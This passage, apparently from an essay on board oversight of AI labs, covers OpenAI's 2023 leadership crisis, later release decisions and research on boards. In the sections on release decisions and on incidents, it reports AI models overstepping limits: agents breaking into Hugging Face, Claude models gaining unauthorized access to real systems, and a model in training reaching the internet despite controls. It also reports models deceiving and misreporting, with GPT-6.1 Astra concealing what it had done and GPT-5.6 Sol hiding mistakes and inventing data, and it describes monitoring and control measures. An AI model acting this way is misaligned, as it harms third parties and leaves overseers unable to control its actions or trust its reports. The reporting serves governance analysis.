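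More detail emerged from Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose and sought $150 billion for its charitable arm. In May 2026, jurors heard former directors and executives describe Altman's conduct at length. Toner testified that the dismissal resulted from "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than any single cause (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) covered the recorded testimony of a former director who had voted against Altman over what the director saw as lies and deception. This sworn evidence agrees with what Toner had been saying since 2023 and makes it hard to argue that the directors invented their complaint about candor after the dismissal.

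The jury rejected Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman (Tabios, 2026). The verdict was on Musk's claims about OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, so it doesn't establish whether Altman misled the board. The judge had remarked that the trial came down to whom the jurors believed, but they could find against Musk without believing Altman about the board.

More of the evidence may become public. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the copyright plaintiffs several depositions, including Altman's and Brockman's. The order concerns the commercial use of copyrighted works, so it will help with the disputes about the board only if the lawyers also asked about them and that testimony is made public.

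### How the directors found out

Executives went to the outside directors privately. Toner testified that the decision to remove Altman began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her. Sutskever told the court he had been thinking about those concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In his October 2025 deposition, he said removing Altman had not seemed feasible while most of the board was friendly to Altman. That changed when several directors left.

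One or more of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, then asked Sutskever for screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, and sent it to the three outside directors in a self-deleting email. He also sent the board a critical memo about Brockman. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't sent the first memo to Altman, Sutskever said Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear if he had known about them.

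This is close to the mutual monitoring that Fama and Jensen describe. Sutskever and Murati knew things that the outside directors didn't, and eventually told them, which supports the view that a board can control decisions it doesn't manage. But it took about a year, and it depended on directors leaving for other reasons. Even Sutskever, who sat on the board, was afraid of being found out. A junior engineer who knew about a skipped safety review would have had much more to lose.

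Fama and Jensen also expect outside directors to arbitrate when insiders disagree, which requires hearing both sides, but OpenAI's directors heard mainly one. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Fortune (2024) had already relayed a New York Times report that the board drew on her criticism of Altman. The memo also repeated a story about why Altman had left Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran. Murati had attributed the story to another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked him about it. Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham has since denied that the firm fired Altman.

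The directors could easily have counted the same evidence twice. Suppose they think an accusation is equally likely to be true or false, and each witness is four times as likely to make it if it is true. One witness raises the probability to 80 per cent, and a second who knows the facts independently raises it to 94 per cent. If the second witness is only repeating the first, the probability stays at 80 per cent. The section on GPT-4 Turbo in Sutskever's memo relied on Murati in this way. He testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board. When he wrote the memo, he thought he knew whether Altman had wanted it to, but he later realized that he knew this only secondhand.

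The memo listed several employees whom the directors might want to interview, but Sutskever didn't recall the directors discussing whether to speak to them. He said the process was rushed because the board lacked experience in such matters, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The memo also included a complaint that Altman had undermined Sutskever himself and set another researcher against him. In Fama and Jensen's theory, such rivalry is why insiders inform on each other. It also gives them their own motives for speaking up, which is a reason to check what they say.

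Checking would have been risky because every extra interview would have made it more likely that Altman would hear about the plan to dismiss him, and the directors believed he would then stop it. An internal auditor could have asked the same questions as part of the job, without revealing that anyone was thinking of dismissing him.

### From 17 to 22 November

The board voted to dismiss Altman on 16 November. It had three insiders and three outsiders, so the outside directors needed Sutskever's vote as well as his evidence. On Friday 17 November, the board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman, who had been left out of the decision, was removed as chair and resigned from the company. According to press reports collected by Tsai (2023), Sutskever told employees that the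 dismissal was not a hostile takeover and that it protected OpenAI's mission.

The directors misjudged the reaction to Altman's dismissal. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. According to WilmerHale's summary, the old board had not expected the dismissal to destabilize the company, and had acted on a shortened timetable without warning key stakeholders, carrying out a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to its concerns.

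At a meeting after the dismissal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. A nonprofit's directors can defend that position because they serve its purpose rather than the survival of its business. But employees who feared for their jobs had little reason to side with directors who might accept the company's collapse. Over the weekend, the directors briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever said he opposed it and that practical obstacles ended the talks.

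The board lost Murati's support because of its secrecy. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI #12* that the directors kept quiet about their evidence largely to protect her as its source, yet didn't explain their reasons even to her. Murati testified that she wanted Altman to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". But she privately supported the board's original decision while discussing a possible return with Altman, according to an automated summary of The Verge's article *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. The directors soon replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch.

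On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group. More than 750 OpenAI employees, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to resign and join them unless the board reinstated Altman and stepped down. Microsoft's offer made the threat believable because employees could expect to keep a good salary and the same colleagues if they left, and might have few colleagues if they stayed. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been about to let them sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion.

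Sutskever signed the letter too. Republic World reports that he feared the company could collapse, publicly regretted his part in the dismissal and voted to bring Altman back. But Altman and Brockman were no longer directors, so Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo held three of the four remaining votes. They had the formal authority to keep Altman out and had read 52 pages of evidence the staff had not seen. They still let him return, which is the strongest support in the episode for the view that bargaining power matters more than knowledge.

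However, the directors had weakened their position by asking several hundred people to give up a successful chief executive without telling them what he had done. If the directors had published a dated list of safety approvals next to Altman's statements about them, some of the staff might have hesitated to sign. Others would probably have signed regardless of the evidence, because they had shares to sell and another job waiting. The board would have had a better chance if it had checked its evidence, found witnesses willing to be named and chosen a lasting successor.

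Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Fortune (2023) reported the next day that he had secured a more favorable board, with Taylor as chair, Summers as a new member and D'Angelo as the only existing director sure of keeping a seat. Taylor and Summers have since written that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, asked them to serve. The outgoing directors won some concessions. Altman agreed to an internal investigation and did not regain his board seat until it ended in March 2024.

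## What boards did in release decisions from 2024 to 2026

Musk's lawsuit revealed much about what OpenAI's directors heard in 2022. Outsiders know much less about the board's role in later releases, although the board has since gained a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) that can halt a release. They know that the committee reviewed one model in 2024 and that OpenAI withheld another on safety grounds in 2026, but not whether any director took part in the decision to withhold it.

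| Release decision | Who announced it | What directors saw, as far as outsiders know | Did the plan change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, September 2024 | OpenAI | The launch criteria and the safety test results | OpenAI reported no change |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Unknown | OpenAI restricted work on the model in August, then released it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's head of safety systems | Unknown | Yes, OpenAI withheld the model |
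| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown, but only approved organizations got access |

### The review of o1

On 16 September 2024, OpenAI announced that the SSC had reviewed o1's safety test results and the criteria the company used to decide whether the model was fit to launch. The criteria are especially useful to directors without technical training, because a list of passed tests doesn't show whether the pass marks were too low. A director who also has the criteria can ask why a mark is 50 per cent and not 30.

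OpenAI didn't give the date of the review or say whether the directors read the full results or a summary. It mentioned no objection from the committee. A preview of o1 was already public when the announcement appeared, so readers can't tell whether the directors finished their review before the release.

The original committee, which included Altman and several technical leaders, probably carried out the o1 review, since OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that the SSC "will become" independent. The review is therefore little evidence of how well outside directors oversee releases on their own.

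The committee did influence the company's general rules. After a 90-day review, it made recommendations in five areas, and OpenAI adopted them. They included more staff for round-the-clock security and tighter limits on which employees can see which information. OpenAI also reorganized its research, safety and policy teams. Outsiders can't tell how much of this the executives would have done anyway. The limits on information may also keep the board from hearing about some problems, because an engineer who sees less of other teams' work is less likely to notice a problem there and mention it to a director.

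### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made several of its most disruptive safety decisions about Astra before the release, while the model was still in training and internal use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped research in which frontier models could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then let individual projects resume after checking each one. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

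On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and extended a new monitoring system to all use of the model with tools. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

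On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. It released the model within days.

Outsiders don't know whether the SSC asked for any of these restrictions, approved them or heard about them afterwards. OpenAI had promised in 2024 to brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and Astra was clearly a major release, but the promise doesn't prove that the briefing took place or show what the directors asked. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI describes the SSC as overseeing such decisions. That could mean that directors read the reports before each release or hear a summary every few months.

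Some press reports went further, including 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese article which stated that the committee had the final say on new releases, including Astra's. This statement slightly overstates the committee's power and does not describe an actual meeting. The article also noted that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents and that OpenAI had not answered questions about his position. Kolter may have had good reason to stay silent, since directors have to keep company information confidential, but his silence leaves the public relying on the company's own account of its safety decisions.

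The directors had more than three weeks to study Astra's safeguards before its release if they had followed its classification since 7 August, but less than a week if they first heard on 1 September that it was a Critical model. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a board that starts investigating so late will often do best to approve.

The OpenAI Foundation announced the appointment of Paul Christiano, the committee's new technical expert, after Astra's release, too late for him to help with that decision. He is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests frontier models, where he stays out of all model evaluations and all matters concerning OpenAI. This protects the government's work from his conflict of interest, but he presumably can't tell the committee what government testers find. Christiano wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement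 nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, so it isn't a verdict on Astra.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's clearest change of plan came on 28 September 2026, when it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what kind of work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said OpenAI wants a model that keeps working when it meets an obstacle, but that such a model may also do things the user never authorized. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models.

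ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* relayed reports that the model was also more deceptive than earlier versions and didn't always disclose what it had or hadn't done. A director could understand this trade-off without training in machine learning, but to judge it, they would also need to know how often and how seriously the model overstepped. Jain's published remarks contain no such figures.

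The Associated Press attributed the decision to concerns among OpenAI's own researchers (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Neither that report nor CBS News mentions the board or the SSC. The simplest reading is that staff objected and leadership agreed, which would fit Fama and Jensen's expectation of checks at every level. The board has nothing to reverse if the safety staff stop a bad release.

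However, the committee could have influenced the decision without voting on it. Suppose the executives gain 10 from a release and lose 20 if the committee publicly halts it. Their expected gain from going ahead is 10 − 30*p*, where *p* is the chance of a halt, so they should drop the plan if *p* is more than one in three. A firm committee would then look idle from outside, because the executives would bring it only proposals that they expected it to accept. An inattentive committee would also look idle, so the public record isn't enough to tell them apart.

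OpenAI was also under unusual pressure that week. It had halted the training of its most advanced models, and its executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Beaumont describes the decision as part of a broader industry push to slow down. If OpenAI had been under less pressure, the researchers might have raised the same concerns and lost the argument. A committee that can halt a release matters most in such a case, but the GPT-6.1 decision doesn't show what the SSC would do.

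OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from the public but, ITPro reports, didn't say whether it would keep testing the model internally. Jain said development had to be safe both inside the company and in users' hands, but described an "extremely high bar" for models that OpenAI ships to users. Directors would need to ask separately what the bar for internal use was and whether the model had met it.

On 5 November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security researchers that the company says it trained to stay within authorized limits. On 17 November, seven weeks after withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, it released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Seven weeks may have been enough to fix the problem. Directors could have checked by asking staff to give GPT-6.2 Astra the tests that its predecessor had failed and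 to show them both sets of results, but outsiders don't know whether they did.

### Restricted and postponed models elsewhere

Other developers have also limited releases, but even less information is available about their boards. ITPro reports that Anthropic refused to release Claude Mythos to the public and gave access only to approved organizations. Anthropic's board has to approve a risk report only when the report relies heavily on the danger from rivals' models, and a company can hardly use that argument for a model that is well ahead of its rivals. The rule is therefore least likely to require board approval for the company's most advanced models, whose dangers people understand least.

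Meta delayed a model in its Muse family in 2026, and Google at first gave only limited access to Gemini 4 Argon. Outsiders cannot tell from either company's safety framework whether the directors took part in the decision.

In November 2026, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to release some models at all, according to an Axios report summarized by Exame. Axios spoke with more than two dozen people who knew about the discussions. The companies' next models did better than any released system in mathematics, science and AI research, but were harder to control in internal tests. The options included keeping future frontier models inside the laboratories and stopping the training of even more advanced ones. Neither company had adopted such a policy for the whole next generation of models.

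If OpenAI kept its best models inside the company, the SSC's power to halt releases would not cover them. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system internal doesn't remove the risk. To oversee such models, a board would therefore have to take part in decisions about training and internal access, and know when staff are making those decisions.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed training as well as releases. On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI got limited access to the internet despite the company's controls. According to IT之家, OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a "control room" that can stop further output from research work within 35 seconds of an instruction, but it is unclear whether a director could give that instruction. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training new advanced models by six weeks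 and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

InfoCom also reported on a proposal that Altman and Brockman published shortly before 1 December. Companies would have to prove that they had adequate safeguards before their models passed an agreed level of capability. OpenAI would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Agreed levels would suit a board, because directors could ask whether a model had passed one without having to understand every test. But OpenAI calculates its published figures with its own code and outsiders can't verify them, so directors would still need someone independent to check them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements,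 such as those from step-by-step reasoning.

### When executives didn't know either

The Hugging Face incident shows that a board can be badly informed even if nobody hides anything. OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorized traffic in May 2026, but they needed an audit in July to understand what it meant. If a director had asked the chief executive in June whether any model had got out of its test environment, the chief executive could honestly have said no. A more useful question would have been whether staff had seen anything they couldn't explain.

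Anthropic was similarly unaware of incidents in its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that, after OpenAI's disclosure, the company searched about 141,000 records of those tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic already had the records, but apparently nobody had searched them for such incidents, so its directors could have obtained every report the executives had and still not learned of them.

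Accounts of the Hugging Face incident give dates for the engineers' first observations and for the audit, but not for when anyone told OpenAI's directors. The directors presumably knew by July, when the company made the break-in public, but they might have heard days earlier or at the same time as everyone else. The timing matters because OpenAI was preparing Astra during those weeks.

OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents in September, the earliest from the previous October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. In one, models in training for GPT-5.6 Sol hid mistakes and made up missing data. A director would have wanted to know this before OpenAI released the model.

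The company also introduced a process that lets any employee flag a suspected incident to the safety and alignment teams, who sort cases by how much investigation they need. OpenAI will publish the simplest cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, while complex cases can take longer. These public deadlines should help directors by making it harder for managers to withhold bad news. But as Asianet Newsable describes the process, the reports go to staff, not to the SSC, so a director might learn about an incident only from the public notice, perhaps after the company had released the model. OpenAI could easily solve this by sending the committee a copy of every report on the day an employee files it.

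### The dispute over the preparedness team

Directors also depend on the staff who assess catastrophic risks, and OpenAI has reorganized that staff several times. In July 2024 it moved Aleksander Madry, its head of preparedness, to a job on AI reasoning, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. OpenAI said he would still work on AI safety. In early 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead preparedness. Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

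In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic model risks, at the end of July. The OECD's incident monitor recorded this as fact, but OpenAI denies it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, first repeated the report and then added a spokesperson's reply, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

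The two sides agree on most of what happened. Senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, such as biological risks and cybersecurity. OpenAI says its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all report to Saachi Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides mainly dispute whether a group organized this way is still a team.

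The reporting lines matter more to the board than the name. Constantin argues that no single team now has a complete view. If so, a director who asks one expert about a model may miss a danger in another expert's field. Disagreements between separate experts could also help the board by revealing a problem. But if the SSC hears only from the head of safety, it will get one summary of all their views. It would learn more by meeting the leaders separately, and OpenAI's promise of regular contact with safety staff gives it a reason to ask for those meetings.

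### The dismissed researchers' letter

A few weeks after the dispute over the team, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact.

On 8 October 2026, the three published a letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and another oversight body, the Mission Advisory Council. In the letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They wanted OpenAI to:

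- keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators;
- avoid changes that would make its models harder to monitor;
- let its safety researchers keep talking openly with outside experts, and state clearly what they may discuss.

The researchers and OpenAI give different reasons for the dismissals. Korbak wrote that a manager told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing company secrets. Wang wrote in the letter that she had accidentally opened a sensitive email and reported the mistake within minutes. She said she had permission to use an executive's account for recruiting and had asked the company to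 remove her access when she no longer needed it.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders referred to "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described, in a statement quoted by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that they appreciated the three researchers' willingness to challenge ideas. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not give more specific reasons.

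Nobody outside the company can decide between these accounts. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the information it wants to protect. The researchers may be right that the company used the policies as a pretext. Either way, the remaining staff don't know exactly what the three did wrong, so a cautious engineer may avoid contacts that OpenAI would allow.

The letter also gives some evidence of what reaches the board. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep models easy to monitor, and according to the letter he did so in discussion with board members and senior executives. At least one safety researcher therefore had direct contact with directors. This contact concerned an industry agreement, and the letter doesn't connect it to any release. The three also mentioned rumours about "a shared board-level memo", which they said nobody at the company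 had raised with them. If a confidential board paper did leak, executives might put less in the next one, and directors would lose information because of someone else's breach.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR, but in November it chose METR as one of its four embedded assessors. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. Wang pointed this out in posts quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, but warned that other employees who raised concerns could be dismissed next.

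Outsiders don't know whether the SSC answered the letter. The committee could investigate because it can require reports from Leadership. It could ask for the full findings against the three researchers and check whether OpenAI had treated other employees the same way for similar conduct. It could also ask for a written rule that any employee may take a safety concern to the committee without permission. Such a rule would protect the channel to the board even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three.

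### Evidence that a board had changed a decision

Good minutes would settle many of these questions. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies record each important decision before they act on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still stop or undo the action. Staff would later add what happened. An independent supervisor would read the full record, while the public would get a summary without the challengers' names so that junior staff could object safely.

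For example, suppose Heron's executives propose releasing the model to all customers. A director asks whether anyone has tested the filter in languages other than English. Staff test it, it does badly, and the executives return with a plan for an English-only release. If the minutes include both plans and the director's question, a reader can see that the board changed the decision. If they include only the second plan and the committee's approval, the board would seem to have accepted the executives' plan without influencing it.

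The date of each entry also matters. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company might log a challenge only after the decision, when it can no longer change anything. They also want the record to cover earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. OpenAI's engineers faced a choice about how to treat an incident when they saw the strange traffic in May. They couldn't have learned from a record what the traffic meant, but a director reading one might have seen that nobody had explained it.

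OpenAI could publish how many release proposals changed after the SSC challenged them, and this would reveal nothing about its models. Executives could inflate this number by asking for a wider release than they wanted and letting the committee cut it back. An outside reviewer would therefore need to see earlier drafts and ask staff which plan they had been preparing to carry out.

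## Whether expert and independent directors oversee better: studies of other companies

For *What do boards really do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) read the minutes of board meetings at eleven Israeli companies and counted how often directors asked for more information, changed a proposal or voted against management. Most other researchers have had to rely on evidence from outside the boardroom, such as profits, share prices and the directors' own share trades. Outsiders can't read the minutes of OpenAI's or Anthropic's board meetings, and none of the studies is about AI developers, but several test the economic models in which uninformed directors approve almost everything.

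### What directors do in meetings

The Israeli government owned nine of the eleven companies outright and about half of the other two. Each company supplied a year of minutes, dated between 2007 and 2009, that recorded what every person said. The minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings in 4,758 pages. According to the 2011 working paper by Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, Schwartz-Ziv classified all 2,459 items by hand.

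The boards disagreed with the chief executive only 2.5 per cent of the time, and in 99 per cent of cases management gave them a single option. But they asked for more information on 8 per cent of the items and took some initiative on 8.1 per cent. One board, for example, rewrote the company's rules on which employees got a car. In 63 per cent of the meetings, the directors asked for more information, took some initiative or voted against the chief executive's wishes at least once. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach call such boards "active monitors".

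The directors rejected all or part of 4.5 per cent of proposals about staff and benefits, but only 1 per cent of those about the business itself. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, the chief executive chose the new partner and told the board afterwards. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. A safety committee that hears about a release after the executives have decided on it would be in a similar position.

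Directors can also approve a proposal after disputing it. Two of the boards wanted large cuts in the annual budget. One chief executive had to write a new budget, but the other said he regarded the directors' interference as close to a vote of no confidence, and his board approved the original. The second case counts as agreement in the figures, although the directors knew what they wanted and gave way. It fits the view that bargaining power matters more than knowledge.

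Boards also differed in how much explanation they demanded. Two chief executives asked their boards to approve expensive early retirement plans. One gave a total cost without explaining how he had calculated it, and his board approved the plan almost at once. The other gave detailed costs, but his directors also wanted to know which employees would qualify and which professions the company would hire from, and they waited until the next meeting for the answers. An AI developer's board could likewise refuse to vote until it knew how the staff had produced a safety score.

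Another chief executive stopped reporting the company's operating figures to the board once they became bad enough. After many months, the directors agreed among themselves that he was the wrong person for the role, and some of them told him so. He found another job, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution. Four of the eleven companies replaced or were replacing their chief executive during the year, and at least two of these departures were forced in ways that outsiders couldn't have detected. A board may therefore look weaker in the public record than it is.

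The sample is small and unusual. Government ministers appointed the directors, who earned $185 to $350 a meeting and whose reappointment didn't depend on the company's results. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect better-paid directors at private companies to be more active. The minutes also leave out private conversations, and a routine contract counts the same as a major investment in the figures.

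Even so, the low refusal rate is a reason for caution in judging an AI developer's board by how rarely it refuses a release. A board that refuses 2.5 per cent of proposals, each independently of the others, has a 60 per cent chance of approving twenty in a row. Twenty releases without a refusal would therefore be poor evidence that a safety committee was passive. The number of times it asked for more information would be better evidence.

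### Why attentive directors still miss things

Directors may fail to spot a problem even if they try hard. *Are Boards Designed to Fail?* (Boivie, Bednar and colleagues, 2016) reviews research on boards and describes them as groups that have to obtain, process and share information. It identifies barriers at the level of the individual director, the board and the company. IEDP's *Barriers to Corporate Governance* counts ten, ranging from board size to company complexity. Ruth Aguilera, one of the researchers, said in Esade's *Are boards of directors incompetent?* that they don't believe boards are "naturally lazy, wicked or incompetent".

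The review draws only on other people's studies, so it can't measure how much each barrier matters. Its argument also applies better to some parts of a board's job than to others. *Corporate boards stop expecting the impossible* (2016), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, treats the review as a challenge to the idea that boards can monitor a large company's daily operations. A model release is a single decision that directors can see coming and set aside a week for. Internal use of models goes on every day, so it is much closer to the work that boards do badly.

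Lack of time is one barrier that researchers have measured. Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, call a board busy if most of its outside directors sit on at least three boards. Companies with busy boards were less profitable, and their boards were less likely to replace the chief executive after poor results. In this respect, busy independent boards were no different from insider-dominated boards. Share prices rose when busy outside directors left. When a director became busy by joining another board, share prices fell at the companies where that director already had a seat. These price changes suggest that the results don't arise simply because struggling companies attract busier directors.

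Adding directors divides the reading among more people but makes it harder for them to agree. In the Israeli minutes, each extra director at a meeting was associated with a 20 per cent higher likelihood of a disagreement with the chief executive and a 28 per cent higher likelihood of a split vote. A larger safety committee might therefore object more often, though more directors may also have attended when a contentious subject was on the agenda.

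Removing executives from the board also has a drawback. Faleye studied boards on which the chief executive is the only insider, and argues that they lose regular access to what the other senior executives know. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) similarly lost its technical leaders in 2024.

### When the law adds outside directors

Simply comparing companies with many and few outside directors can't show whether those directors help, because companies often add them after bad results. The directors may then appear to cause problems they were hired to solve. Researchers therefore look for cases in which a new rule changed the board for reasons unrelated to the company's results.

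In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to have only independent directors on their audit committees. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq then required most companies to have boards with a majority of independent directors. Some companies already met these rules and others had to change. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) used this difference to estimate how outside directors affect company performance.

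Duchin and colleagues found that additional outside directors improved performance when outsiders could easily learn about the company and worsened it when this was hard. The following figures come from a 2007 draft and may differ from the published ones. Of the 2,897 companies in the sample, 36 per cent did not yet meet the Act's requirement in 2000. By 2005, the rule had led these companies to raise their share of outside directors by about 11 percentage points, or roughly one seat on a board of ten.

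The draft used stock analysts' earnings forecasts to measure how hard a company was to understand. A company counted as hard to understand if few analysts followed it, their forecasts were far from the actual result, or they disagreed with each other. The table gives the estimated effect of raising the share of outside directors by ten percentage points.

| Measure, 2000 to 2005 | Companies that were easy to understand | Companies that were hard to understand |
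|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 2.9 points higher | 3.9 points lower |
| Market value relative to assets | 19% higher | 31% lower |
| Share returns over the period | 88% higher | 69% lower |

Across all companies, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, which may be why many earlier studies found that outside directors made no difference. The result also fits the view that directors without specific knowledge have little real authority, and suggests that they can even do harm.

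It is hard to believe, however, that changing one seat in ten could raise a company's share returns by 88 per cent, so the direction of the results is more credible than their size. In the draft's main equation, the cost of information appears only in combination with the change in outside directors. If companies that were hard to understand did worse in those years for some other reason, their poor performance could show up in the results as an effect of their new directors.

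The companies that had to change were not a random sample either. Kay and Vojtech (2015), in *Corporate governance responses to director rule changes*, point out that independent boards were already becoming more common, and these companies had still chosen not to have one. The companies may have had good reasons that also affected their later results.

Some companies also complied with the rules without making their boards much more independent. Wintoki and Xi (2019), in *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance*, found that companies replaced insiders with outsiders who had social connections to management. Others reclassified existing directors, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017). However, the study that post describes mostly supports the view that the earlier boards had suited their companies. If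 many of the new directors were the chief executive's friends, that friendship, rather than a lack of knowledge about the company, might explain the damage at companies that were hard to understand.

Results from other countries are also mixed. Dahya and McConnell (2007), in *Board Composition, Corporate Performance, and the Cadbury Committee Recommendation*, found that British companies improved after they added outside directors to meet a standard recommended in 1992. But the standard was voluntary, so the companies that followed it may have been the ones that expected to benefit. In Japan, Morikawa compared listed companies, which had rapidly added outside directors, with unlisted ones. He found no significant effect on profitability or productivity, at least in the short run, and the listed companies did not invest more or take more risks.

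For an AI developer, the analysts' forecasts may measure the wrong kind of knowledge. Analysts could predict a developer's sales quite accurately and still not know whether its models detect safety tests. By the study's measure, such a company could count as easy to understand even if its directors found a release very hard to judge.

### Whether companies then tell outsiders more

Duchin and colleagues treat the difficulty of getting information as fixed, but new directors might persuade executives to explain more. Armstrong, Core and Guay tested this in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* (2014), using the stock exchanges' rule that a majority of directors must be independent. They studied 1,849 companies from about 2000 to 2004. At the companies that had to change their boards to comply, the share of independent directors rose by an average of 18 percentage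 points.

To gauge how much outsiders knew, the study used the gap between the prices at which traders will buy and sell a company's shares. Traders widen this gap when they fear that the other side knows something they don't, and researchers can estimate how much of the gap comes from that fear. In a 2013 manuscript of the study, the part due to that fear fell by about 6 per cent after the typical increase in independent directors. Companies also published forecasts of their own results more often, and more analysts followed them.

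Some companies became more transparent before the new directors arrived, perhaps because good candidates would not join a board that had too little information. Others did so afterwards, possibly because the new directors insisted on it. Transparency improved more at companies that added independent directors than at those that met the rule by removing insiders. It also improved more where the audit committee had to become independent at the same time.

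These results are some of the best evidence that what a board knows can change. In Adams and Ferreira's theory, a chief executive tells a stricter board less, but the companies Armstrong and colleagues studied told the public more on average. The results don't directly contradict the theory, because they cover only public information. A chief executive could publish more forecasts and still leave a worrying test result out of the board's papers.

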